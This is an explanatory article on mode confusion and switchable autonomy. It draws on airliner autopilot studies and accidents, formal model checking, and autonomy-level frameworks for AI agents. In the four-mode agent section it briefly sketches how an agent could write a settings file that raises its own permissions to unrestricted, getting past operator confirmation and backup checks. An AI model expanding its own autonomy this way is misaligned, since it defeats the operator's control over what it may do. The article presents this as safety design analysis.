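# Switchable autonomy: mode changes in aircraft, weapons, cars and AI agents

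## Modes, mode changes and levels of autonomy

Switchable autonomy is an automated system's ability to switch between working under close human supervision and acting alone. A button press, a settings file or a software update can trigger the switch, and some systems switch by themselves. Examples include airliner autopilots, air-defence batteries, cars with driver assistance, and AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a file system or a web browser. Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation psychology, where several groups began studying pilots' trouble with autopilot settings in the early 1990s, and computer scientists joined them later.

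Suppose a small firm asks an agent to free up space on a shared server by deleting files that nobody needs. The agent finds a large folder that nobody has opened in four years and wrongly concludes that it can go, though it holds the only copy of the firm's tax records. If the agent is set to ask before each deletion, the folder's name appears on someone's screen for them to approve or reject, but if it is set to delete without asking, the folder is gone before anyone sees its name. The model, tools, task and mistake are the same under both settings.

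The cautious setting, in which the agent asks before acting, also has risks. The person at the screen may approve forty requests without reading them. If that person has gone home, the job stops at the first question and the server fills up overnight. We therefore can't say whether an agent is safe without knowing its setting. Someone who wrongly believes that the agent will ask may also leave it unattended, expecting it to wait for approval.

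### Modes and the parts of a mode change

Engineers call such a setting a mode. Nancy Leveson, a software-safety researcher at MIT, and her colleagues defined a mode as a mutually exclusive set of system behaviours. "Mutually exclusive" means that only one mode can be active at a time, so the agent cannot both wait for permission and not wait. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) compares eight definitions from the literature, including Leveson's, and finds nearly complete agreement. In large machines, each subsystem has its own modes, so *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) describes the status of a whole system as a vector, with one active mode per component.

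Bredereke and Lankenau add that two modes differ only if the system's future behaviour, seen from outside, differs in a way that is relevant to safety. Switching to a dark colour scheme, for example, is not a mode change. Two settings with different names but the same behaviour are one mode, and a single setting that behaves in two ways depending on something hidden is two modes.

A car's cruise control shows how a mode change works. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, split it into five levels, from off to fully automatic. A driver sets the speed at 40 miles per hour, then presses the accelerator and drives at 60. The cruise control stays engaged but no longer governs the speed. When the driver lifts the foot, the car slows, and at 40 the cruise control takes over again. That change has four parts:

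- The trigger is the event that sets it off: the speed falling to 40.
- The condition is whatever else must hold at that moment: here, that the cruise control is still engaged. If the driver had touched the brake on the way down, the condition would fail and the car would go on slowing.
- The initiator is the party that makes the change, in this case the machine.
- The effect is what differs afterwards. The computer, and no longer the driver's foot, sets the speed.

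*Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design* (Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues) uses a slightly coarser scheme, in which an event triggers a transition and the transition produces an action. "Event" here covers both the trigger and the condition. Separating the two is useful when the same trigger leads to different modes under different conditions.

The operator, the system or a configuration (a default, a settings file or an update) may initiate a mode change. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) studied systems that adapt to a user's changing needs, often without explicit instructions, and classified both the adaptations and the mechanisms that trigger them. Degani and colleagues allowed only for human and machine controllers. Configurations deserve a separate category because the person who wrote one may be a stranger to the operator and may have written it months earlier,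 though one could argue that this is still a human acting at a distance. Defaults are the easiest to overlook. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, had to approve each action by default, so a user who never opened the settings was working in a mode that the company had picked.

Rodriguez and colleagues call a mode change indirect when the automation makes it without an explicit command from the operator. It makes sense to also include changes that the operator triggers as a side effect of pressing a key for another purpose. For the operator, nearly every change that comes from a configuration is indirect.

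### Losing track of the mode

Mode awareness is the operator's knowledge of the current mode and of what the system will do next in it. Knowing what it will do next is the hard part. On the car that Andre and Degani describe, the cruise-control switches look the same whether the driver has never set a speed or has set one and overridden it. Even a driver who understands the system perfectly cannot tell from the controls what the car will do when they lift their foot off the accelerator. A mode display (a lamp, text or sound that indicates the active mode) would remove the ambiguity, but that car had none.

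In mode confusion, the operator believes that the system is in a different mode from the one it is in, or misunderstands what the mode does. The error can stay hidden for a while. Bredereke and Lankenau illustrate this with a toy machine that has four modes and a user whose mental model of it has only three. If the user presses *a*, *b*, *a*, *a*, the mental model diverges from the machine at the *b*, but the machine's responses still match the user's expectations until the last press. Similarly, if an agent that can delete files has stopped asking for permission, its operator won't notice while the agent only reads files.

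Their formal definition uses CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that exchange events. A trace is a sequence of events that a process can perform. A failure is a trace paired with a set of events that the process may then refuse. Process P refines process S when

traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S).

Considering only behavior that affects safety, a mode confusion occurs exactly when the operator perceives the machine doing something that their expectations rule out, or failing to do something that they guarantee. Formally, the machine as perceived does not refine the machine as expected.

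Leveson's group had set a stricter standard, under which any divergence between the two models counts as mode confusion. Bredereke and Lankenau deliberately relax it, so that an operator who knows the machine might do either of two things is not confused when it does one of them. That is reasonable for a wheelchair or an autopilot. It fits AI agents less well, because freedom from mode confusion is a weaker property than mode awareness. Someone who expects a language model to do almost anything can hardly be confused by it in this sense, but can hardly supervise it either.

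Mode confusion can arise because the operator never learned how the system works, simplified it wrongly, missed an event, or understood the system correctly but made a slip, such as forgetting which mode came last. Training can supply missing knowledge, but it does little about an event that the system never shows. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) attributes the damage to the inappropriate control actions that follow from a false picture of the system. When a system runs by itself, doing nothing can be such an action.

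### Levels of autonomy

An autonomy level is coarser than a mode. It ranks how much a system may do without new human input. Several recent frameworks for AI agents start from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines five levels by the role left to the user. The paper follows one request through all five levels, keeping the model, tools and computer the same. The request comes from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

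| Level | User's role | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search queries and summarises on demand |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both edit a plan and divide the work; the user can take over any part at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and stops for direction; the user comments but cannot take over |
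| L4 | Approver | The agent comes to the user only when stuck, for example at a login screen, or for a sign-off |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require a strong agent to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. Their argument rests on sketches rather than measurements, but sketches are enough to support a claim about what designers can do.

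Many people still tie autonomy to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and it describes a scale by Morris and colleagues (2023) on which higher autonomy comes as capability advances. The test that Feng and colleagues propose also links the two. An evaluator runs the agent alone, then adds more user involvement each round until the agent reaches a pass mark, and sets the autonomy level by how much help it needed. An agent that often fails but never asks anyone anything would be about as autonomous as possible by their definition, yet it could come out near the bottom on their test. The definition seems the better guide, since an overseer would want such an agent rated near the top of the scale.

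They also separate autonomy from agency, which is roughly what the agent's tools let it do. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) divide agency into five levels, from reasoning over supplied text up to write operations that are hard to undo, such as payments. They doubt that designers can set autonomy and agency independently in practice. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so its agency has to be limited to what it can handle reliably. They also point out that whether an action can be reversed doesn't depend on who authorised it, so an approved payment is as hard to recall as an unapproved one.

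A framework from ExxonMobil turns the separation into a review procedure. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, rate what a system can do from C1, a pattern recogniser for instance, to C5, a system able to run an operation independently. A separate scale covers what the organisation allows:

- A1: the agent runs a bounded task when a person calls it.
- A2: it gives advice, and people carry out every action.
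- A3: it acts under supervision.
- A4: it pursues a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving single steps.
- A5: it holds delegated authority under policies that people wrote beforehand.

Reviewers first rate a system's capability, and the rating caps its autonomy level. They then choose a level by weighing impact, reversibility and accountability. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. Its capability is rated C4, but it runs at autonomy level A3 because unsupervised repairs could corrupt data downstream. The company could also lower it to A2 and later raise it again without reassessing its capability, which is effectively a mode change.

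Zheng and colleagues fairly criticize Feng's group for offering no procedure for assessing capability or the consequences of a given level. But the cap Zheng's group proposes is a rule that reviewers apply, and nothing physical prevents the worrying combination of a C2 system running with A4 permissions.

The same level number can mean different things in different frameworks. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also treats autonomy as separate from permission to act, but its A2 means acting after approval, and its A3 means acting without approval within set bounds. At ExxonMobil, an A2 system does not act at all. A level's meaning can also change when one paper adapts another's scale. In Feng and colleagues' L5, the human can only switch the system off, but Safin and Balta adapt L5 so that the human "can intervene".

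### An agent with four modes

The AI agent on the shared server might have four permission modes. A permission mode is a setting that determines which actions an agent may take without asking its user.

- **Read only.** The agent can open and search files but cannot change them.
- **Ask first.** Every change waits for the operator's yes.
- **Automatic review.** A classifier, here a second AI model, allows or blocks each change in the operator's place.
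- **Unrestricted.** Every action runs at once.

We assume for now that these are enforced modes, meaning that software outside the AI model applies the limits. An instruction to the model not to change files would be a much weaker limit.

The four modes do not correspond neatly to the five user roles. Read only restricts what the agent can do but does not determine how autonomous it is. Safin and Balta give the example of a read-only agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings for a supervisor, without anyone approving its steps. Ask first belongs near the bottom of the scale if every step needs approval, and at L4 if only the consequential ones do. Automatic review is the hardest to place. A classifier checks every change, but it is not the user, whom Feng and colleagues define as whoever made the request. Measured by user involvement, the agent is therefore close to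 L5.

The table lists the ways this agent can change mode. Two of them switch it to a fallback mode, which a system enters when it cannot continue in its current mode.

| From | To | Trigger | Condition | Initiator | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Ask first | Operator selects it | None | Operator | Agent may propose changes; each waits for a yes |
| Ask first | Automatic review | Operator selects it | Classifier is running | Operator | Classifier decides on new requests; one already on screen still needs the operator |
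| Any | Unrestricted | Operator selects it and confirms | Backup is less than a day old | Operator | Every action runs at once |
| Any | Read only | Operator presses stop | None | Operator | Agent can change nothing; waiting requests lapse |
| Automatic review | Ask first (fallback) | Classifier stops responding | Operator is logged in | System | Changes wait for the operator |
| Automatic review | Read only (fallback) | Classifier stops responding | No operator is logged in | System | Agent can read but change nothing |
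| Ask first | Automatic review | Update installs a new default | Operator has never chosen a mode | Configuration | Questions stop appearing |
| Any | Whatever the file names | Agent opens a folder with a settings file in it | File names a mode | Configuration | Depends on the file |

Scales of autonomy don't describe how a system moves between levels. Weber and Taneja (2026) criticise several scales for this, including Feng's, and specify these moves in *The Digital Apprentice*. In their design, an agent gains autonomy on a given skill only when there is evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, while the system lowers the level automatically when quality drops. The main evidence is the correction rate, the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. It must be lower than it was three batches earlier and below a fixed ceiling. If the system has a validated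 automatic quality scorer, enough of the batch must pass that too. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, so they recommend inserting periodic checks into the reviewer's work.

Under their rule, both fallbacks in the table are acceptable because they only reduce autonomy. The update breaks the rule because it hands the operator's decisions to a classifier, which nobody authorises for this agent. The settings file is worse because it can put the agent in unrestricted mode without the confirmation and fresh backup that an operator would need. The agent can also write files once it leaves read only mode, so it could create the settings file itself. In ask first mode, the operator would see a request to save a small text file and would quite possibly approve it. The agent would then gain more autonomy the next time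 it opened that folder.

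## Airliner autopilots and the evidence for mode confusion

Early autopilots had few modes, and only the pilot switched between them. In the late 1970s, manufacturers began connecting the autopilot to the navigation system (Albano, Fregnani and Andrade, 2022, *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*). The combination grew into the flight management system, which can control an airliner from takeoff to landing. Pilots type in a route with its altitudes and speeds, then engage one mode that follows the route laterally and another that follows it vertically. If air traffic control asks for something different, pilots can dial a heading, speed or altitude into a separate panel and engage a simpler mode to reach it.

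By 2004 a typical airliner had about 25 modes, according to Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008). Thrust, vertical path and lateral path each have their own modes, so several are active at once, and they affect one another. For example, a 737-300 programmed to start descending at a certain point will fly level past it unless the pilot has also dialled a lower altitude into the panel, because the panel's altitude overrides the programmed one. The main mode display is a row of abbreviations at the top of the screen in front of each pilot.

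### A survey, training sessions and a simulated flight

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, took the example of the missed descent from their survey of 737-300 pilots at one airline. They sent out 887 forms and got 135 back. The survey asked pilots to describe times when the flight management system had surprised them, and any modes they did not understand. Vertical navigation caused the most trouble, and 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Typically, the pilot had selected a fixed rate of climb or descent, the airspeed went out of range, and the autopilot switched to a different mode to correct it. The rate of climb or descent could then change dramatically.

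Sarter also watched ten crews training for the same aircraft. They learned the routine procedures within a few sessions, but late in training many still could not explain how the modes related to each other.

The two researchers then designed a simulated flight around the problems they had collected. Twenty airline pilots flew the route, Los Angeles to San Francisco, in about an hour on a 737-300 training device. Fourteen had used such cockpits on scheduled flights, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what each participant did and asked questions in quiet moments.

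Most participants handled the routine tasks well but had trouble with the unusual ones. Just before takeoff, each had to say how they would abandon it at 40 knots with the autothrottle (the system that sets engine power) switched on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot must disconnect it. Sixteen of the twenty left out that step, though three of them remembered it when prompted. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and did not know why it was needed.

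Only five pilots knew at what height the go-around mode, used for abandoning a landing, becomes available. Seven knew no way to leave the approach mode after it had locked on to the runway's radio beams, and another seven gave a method that works but also at least one that does not. When the experimenters cut off the beam that guides the descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they had been looking straight at the instrument from which the indications had disappeared.

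We can't estimate how common these gaps are among pilots from twenty volunteers. The pilots were also only asked about the aborted takeoff, and in a real one some of the sixteen might have held the levers back by force. But the pilots did worse than Sarter and Woods had expected from survey answers, and some were surprised by their own mistakes. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can fly for years using a few familiar modes, and the situations that would expose what they don't know are rare.

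Earlier research on mode error had dealt with devices such as word processors, which do nothing until the user acts. To make a mode error on one, the user has to enter a command that means something else in the current mode. Sarter and Woods argued that this account was too narrow for automation that changes modes by itself, such as when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or approaches an unsafe speed. With this kind of automation, a pilot can also make a mode error by missing a change and failing to intervene. The consequences may take a long time to appear, since one instruction can set off a long sequence of automatic actions. Pilots can't watch the mode display continuously, so they have to predict when a change is coming and look at the right moment.

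Sarter and Woods give the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore as an example. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the one selected earlier, which also triggered a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot maintains speed by lowering the nose. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't realise how close the aircraft was to the earlier altitude, and so had no reason to expect a mode change or look for one.

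### Six features that invite mode confusion

*Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) explains that Leveson's group used these studies to identify design features that make mode confusion more likely. Rodriguez and colleagues list six of these features, and each has a cockpit example. Two of the examples below come from their own model of a flight management system, which they based loosely on that of the MD-11 airliner.

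- Ambiguous interfaces: the same control or display means different things in different modes. On one airliner that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots enter vertical speed and flight path angle through the same display, where 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees.
- Inconsistent behaviour: similar situations require different responses. In Rodriguez and colleagues' model, the message "ADD DRAG" means that the pilot must apply the speed brakes. "REDUCE DRAG" requires nothing from the pilot, because the system will add thrust if the speed keeps falling.
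- Indirect mode changes: in 2007 a 737-700 was turning to an assigned heading when it flew through another aircraft's wake. Rosenkrans quotes the captain's report that the autoflight system dropped the mode that follows the heading, neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft ended up about 70 degrees off course.
- Poor feedback: the operator cannot see what the system is doing. If the aircraft in the MD-11-like model is descending too fast to meet a speed limit, the automation levels it off and enters an overspeed mode. The pilot sees a message about the speed, but the mode display stays the same.
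- Limits on operator authority: the system does not let the operator do something. Six pilots in the 737 survey reported being unable to leave the approach mode when they needed to. One crew, told by air traffic control to stop descending and turn, tried two other modes without success and finally switched off all the automatic flight systems.
- Unintended side effects: an action has an effect besides the one the operator wanted. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami was absorbed in a landing-gear problem when light pressure on the control wheel disengaged the mode holding their altitude. MITRE, a US research organisation, includes the fatal crash that followed in a list of automation accidents.

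Confusing an autopilot's vertical speed mode with its flight path angle mode can cause a fatal crash. According to the official report on a 1992 A320 crash in France, quoted by Rosenkrans, the aircraft descended abnormally steeply because the crew believed they had selected a different vertical mode. Johnson and Pritchett (2007), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether pilots would notice such an error. Twelve airline pilots flew simulated approaches using flight path angle, and on one approach an experimenter secretly triggered vertical speed instead. Ten failed to notice the rapid descent before the aircraft was well off its proper path.

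The list as a whole has weaker support because it comes largely from cases in which something went wrong, and there is no comparable record of trouble-free designs with the same features. It is still a useful guide to where to look for problems. Leveson later applied formal analysis to an altitude error on the MD-88.

### How common is mode confusion?

Joshi and colleagues cite two figures from the 1990s that recur in this literature. An MIT study attributed 184 incidents to problems with mode awareness. The incidents came from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from pilots and others. In a survey of 1,268 pilots, 73% said they had accidentally selected a wrong mode.

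Neither figure measures how often mode confusion happens. According to Albano and colleagues, the MIT researchers found their 184 incidents among 300 reports they examined, so the number depends on how many reports they read. The survey comes from the *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998) by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation (BASI), which distributed 5,023 forms through airlines in the Asia-Pacific region and got a quarter back. The captains who replied averaged more than 12,000 flying hours, and someone who had selected one wrong mode in all that time could truthfully have answered yes.

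Self-reports are good evidence that a problem exists, and they often explain how it arose. It is much harder to estimate from them how often the problem occurs. Pilots who have had a problem may be more likely to reply, which would inflate the figures, but BASI warned that pilots under-report errors because they fear the consequences or consider the errors trivial. Pilots also can't report being in the wrong mode if they never noticed it. We don't know how large these biases are, so we can't correct for them.

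Albano and colleagues' newer survey did ask about frequency, and the 145 Brazilian airline pilots who answered reported an average of two mode confusions a year. Less experienced pilots reported more, and most cases occurred in the final stages of flight. The vertical navigation modes caused the most confusion. A short-haul pilot may make several hundred flights a year, so two cases a year is a low rate per flight, but it would add up to thousands of cases a year at a large airline. A 2013 US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) report, which Albano and colleagues cite, also concluded that mode confusion errors were continuing.

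Boeing's research doesn't rely on pilots' memories. The mode display briefly draws a green box around each change, but pilots failed to detect 30–40% of the changes, according to the researchers Rosenkrans quotes. Pilots who miss the box aren't necessarily confused, since they may already have expected the change. But the misses mean that the display can't be relied on to correct pilots who expected something else.

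*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports that simulator studies reveal many problems, while ordinary flights have occasional mode errors, most of which do no harm and a few of which contribute to accidents. Pilots usually discover the error from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, so they may have little time to recover.

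### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 arriving from South Korea hit the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco, killing three of its 291 passengers. The pilot flying was a captain training on the 777. The instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a third pilot was observing. The plane was well above the proper descent path five nautical miles from the runway, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

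The trainee selected flight level change speed to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. Less than a minute earlier, he had set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. An NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said he had apparently forgotten this. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb. The trainee had not announced the mode, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps.

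The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This triggered another mode change, this time in the autothrottle:

- The trigger was the pilot moving the levers by hand.
- The condition was that flight level change speed was active.
- The initiator was the system, which put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD.
- The effect was that the autothrottle stopped controlling the airspeed and left the levers at idle.

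Cox, an NTSB investigator, explains that on older aircraft, a pilot who wanted to adjust the thrust briefly had to disengage the autothrottle first. HOLD removes that need, but none of the three pilots noticed that the autothrottle had entered it.

The crew then nearly restored speed control by accident. Each pilot has a flight director, which displays steering guidance, and if both are off while the autopilot is off, the autothrottle goes back to controlling speed. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both off and then turning the instructor's back on. The instructor loosely followed it, but the two switches were never off at the same time. Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention the practice, according to the NTSB investigators' presentation *Operational Factors*.

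The trainee believed the automation would resume controlling the speed after he moved the levers. He told investigators he was "astonished" that it had not, FlightGlobal reported. The instructor thought the autothrottle was set to maintain 137 knots, the correct approach speed, according to MPR News' *NTSB* (2013). The instrument readings were at first consistent with these beliefs, because the speed was supposed to fall to 137 knots and did so at about 500 feet. But then it kept falling. The aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, so it would take 15 seconds to go from 500 feet to 200, where the crew realised they were too low and too slow. The instructor added full power below 100 feet, too late for the aircraft to climb away.

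### Design, training or monitoring?

Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the airspeed but also blamed the aircraft's design. According to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), the airline argued that the pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain a safe speed and that Boeing should have designed it to do so after entering HOLD mode. Asiana also said the autothrottle's inconsistent logic had disabled the protection against flying too slowly, and wanted a low-speed warning that pilots could hear in time to recover. Boeing replied that "numerous cues", both visual and tactile, had alerted the crew, according to AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014).

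The NTSB identified the probable cause as the crew's mismanagement of the descent, unintended deactivation of speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing. It listed the complexity of the automation, Boeing's inadequate documentation of it and Asiana's inadequate training as contributing factors. One board member, Robert Sumwalt, said he did not think crew competency was the problem, because the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something it was not designed to do.

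The case against the crew is strong because they could have avoided the crash without understanding HOLD. Their displays showed the airspeed. At 500 feet the engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending too fast. Under Asiana's procedures, either condition should have made them abandon the landing. But mode confusion was partly responsible for their failure to monitor the airspeed, because they believed the autothrottle was controlling it. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. A clearer design might have prevented both the confusion and the monitoring failure.

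Better training might have helped too. Asiana encouraged pilots to use as much automation as possible, and they usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. Outside a simulator, the trainee had never flown a visual approach in a 777 without the radio descent beam. Still, teaching pilots that HOLD does not control speed may not be enough. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, some pilots could explain the autothrottle's behaviour during takeoff but failed to apply it during the aborted takeoff.

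Years before the crash, Woods and Sarter argued that such accidents come from poor coordination between crews and machines, so it is a mistake to choose between blaming human error and blaming excessive automation. They also noted that designers often reply that the system "performed as designed". The 777's autothrottle did perform as designed, but that is a poor defence when the design is hard to understand. The NTSB therefore called for both a simpler design and better training.

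The NTSB also called for a new low-speed warning that takes account of speed, altitude and the time the engines need to respond. The existing warning was meant to prevent stalls at cruising altitude and came too late for an aircraft near the ground with its engines at idle. The proposed warning could help even a crew that did not know which mode the autothrottle was in.

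## Using a model checker to find dangerous mode changes

Accident investigations and simulator studies reveal a confusing mode change only after a crew has run into it. Engineers can also search the design for such changes with a model checker. This program takes a simplified description of a system, checks every state the system can reach, and reports any that violate an invariant, which is a statement that must be true in every state. Hardware and protocol designers were already using model checkers in the 1990s, when researchers tried one on an autopilot that had surprised a crew in a NASA simulator.

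### The climb past 5,000 feet

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) retells a case that Everett Palmer of NASA reported. One of 22 crews flying two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when it received clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there.

1. The captain set 5,000 feet on the panel. This armed altitude capture, which meant that the autopilot would stop the climb at that height. The captain also selected vertical speed mode, at about 2,000 feet per minute.
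2. Passing 4,000 feet, the captain switched to a mode that climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant. Altitude capture was still armed.
3. Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to begin levelling off. It entered a separate mode for this by itself and disarmed altitude capture, since the new mode had taken over the job.
4. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. The autopilot went back to vertical speed mode, and nothing was left to stop the climb.

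As the aircraft went through its assigned altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed the altitude hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet as a voice warning sounded.

The captain's explanation was wrong. Altitude capture had armed and then disarmed, and the only sign was a label disappearing from the mode display. According to *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a lecture slide on the case, the pilot had looked at the altimeter, the vertical speed and the mode display before reaching for the wheel. The mode changed as the pilot reached. Closer monitoring would probably not have helped, because nobody can read a display and stop their hand in a tenth of a second.

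### Rushby's model

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, set out to find this surprise automatically. Both the autopilot and a pilot's mental model of it can be written as a few variables and rules for changing them. A model checker can then run the two side by side through every possible sequence of events and check whether they ever disagree.

We can't know what the captain's mental model was, so Rushby chose a plausible one. In it, the pilot believes that the mode determines how the aircraft climbs and that altitude capture determines whether the climb has a limit. The pilot also believes that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. This mental model leaves out the levelling-off mode, which a pilot can reasonably treat as a detail of how capture works.

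Two variables describe the autopilot and one describes the pilot's belief:

- `pitch_mode` is `vert_speed`, `ias` (constant airspeed), `alt_cap` (levelling off) or `alt_hold`.
- `capture_armed` is true or false.
- `ideal_capture` is true if the pilot believes that the climb has a limit.

The model contains no altitudes, speeds or dials. Six rules, three of which share the first row below, describe everything that can happen.

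| Event | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed, constant airspeed or altitude hold | `pitch_mode` changes to match |
| Pilot presses the capture button | `capture_armed` and `ideal_capture` both flip |
| Aircraft gets near the altitude | If `capture_armed` is true, `pitch_mode` becomes `alt_cap` and `capture_armed` becomes false |
| Aircraft arrives at the altitude | If capture is armed or the autopilot is levelling off, `pitch_mode` becomes `alt_hold`; `capture_armed` and `ideal_capture` become false |

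The autopilot will stop the climb if capture is armed or if it is already levelling off. The pilot's belief is therefore correct when

ideal_capture = (capture_armed or pitch_mode = alt_cap).

Rushby gave the model to Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a tool from Stanford University. It took 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer to find a sequence that breaks this invariant.

| Event | `pitch_mode` | `capture_armed` | `ideal_capture` |
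|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `vert_speed` | false | false |
| Pilot presses the capture button | `vert_speed` | true | true |
| Aircraft gets near the altitude | `alt_cap` | false | true |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | `vert_speed` | false | true |

In the last row the pilot believes that there is a limit and there isn't one. This is what happened in the simulator.

### Repairs that cause new surprises

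Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already found the problem by checking a formal specification by hand for indirect mode changes (one of the six features that make mode confusion more likely). They proposed keeping capture armed while the aircraft levels off and disarming it only when the autopilot enters altitude hold. Rushby made that change and ran Murφ again.

The model checker found a different fault, which the repair had introduced. If the pilot arms capture and then presses altitude hold partway up, the repaired autopilot disarms capture, but the pilot still believes it is armed. If the pilot then resumed the climb, the climb would have no altitude limit. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their solution might conflict with other goals of the system, and Rushby confirmed that their specification had the same fault. Palmer later co-wrote *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*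 (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999), which also reports faults in the proposed fixes.

Rushby next let altitude hold suspend capture without disarming it. Murφ then found that a pilot who presses the capture button a second time while the aircraft is levelling off will believe that the limit is gone, although the aircraft will still level off. Rushby's last repair made the system ignore the button in that mode. Murφ searched all seven states the system could now reach and found no violation.

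That result is weaker than it looks, because the rule for the capture button changes the autopilot and the pilot's belief together. As a result, the pilot in the model automatically knows when the button stops working, even though this pilot was not supposed to be thinking about the levelling-off mode at all. Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, point out that Rushby's method codes the machine and the mental model as a single set of rules. This repair shows why they favour tools that keep the two apart.

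Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule, called "whoops", that could flip the pilot's belief at any moment. The cockpit in this version had a light that was on whenever capture was armed, and the pilot checked it before each action. With the light and the earlier repairs, the pilot's belief was correct after every action. But the model treats looking at the light and acting on it as one step, so the autopilot can't change mode in between, whereas in the simulator it did. The light alone would not have protected the captain from such a change, but the repaired design would have, because levelling off no longer disarms capture.

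### Finding faults and proving their absence

A simplified model is good enough for finding faults because each error trace is a short sequence of steps that engineers can try on the real system. If the surprise happens there too, it doesn't matter what the model left out. If it doesn't, they have lost some time and can add the missing detail to the model. Rushby argues from experience with hardware and protocols that searching all of a simplified model usually finds more problems than testing part of the real system, though he wants model checking to supplement trials with pilots, not replace them.

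When the tool finds no bad state, it gives no sequence of steps to try, and the result is only as reliable as the model. Some simplifications are still safe. Rushby's rules allow the aircraft to arrive at an altitude before getting near it, which is physically impossible. But if a model allows everything the real system can do and more, and still never reaches a bad state, the real system won't either. Leaving behaviour out is riskier. The model has no autothrottle, so checking it cannot reveal a fault that involves one. Rushby also did not know whether the rules matched the real MD-88, which is fine for demonstrating a method but would not be for certifying an aircraft.

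### Claiming that no other way exists

A designer may also want a complete list of the ways into a particular mode. Joshi and colleagues did this in 2003 for a realistic specification of a flight guidance system, the part of an autopilot that works out how the aircraft should pitch and roll. One of its modes, ROLL, is a default that pilots never select directly. It becomes active when another mode switches off, so there are many ways into it. A committee of engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists had flagged it as potentially confusing.

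The researchers began with 19 known ways into ROLL and checked each one. Many turned out to have exceptions. For example, pressing a certain switch while the mode display was off led to ROLL, unless someone pressed the heading switch at the same moment. After correcting these, they claimed that the list was complete:

if the system enters ROLL, then way 1 or way 2 or … or way 19 has just occurred.

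They thought this might be false and tried to prove it to find out how. Each counterexample is a way into the mode that nobody had listed. The analyst adds it to the list and tries again until the proof succeeds, which here happened with 21 ways on the list. Neither of the two additions was surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the specification well had missed them. Pilots and engineers can then review the full list and decide which ways into the mode are acceptable.

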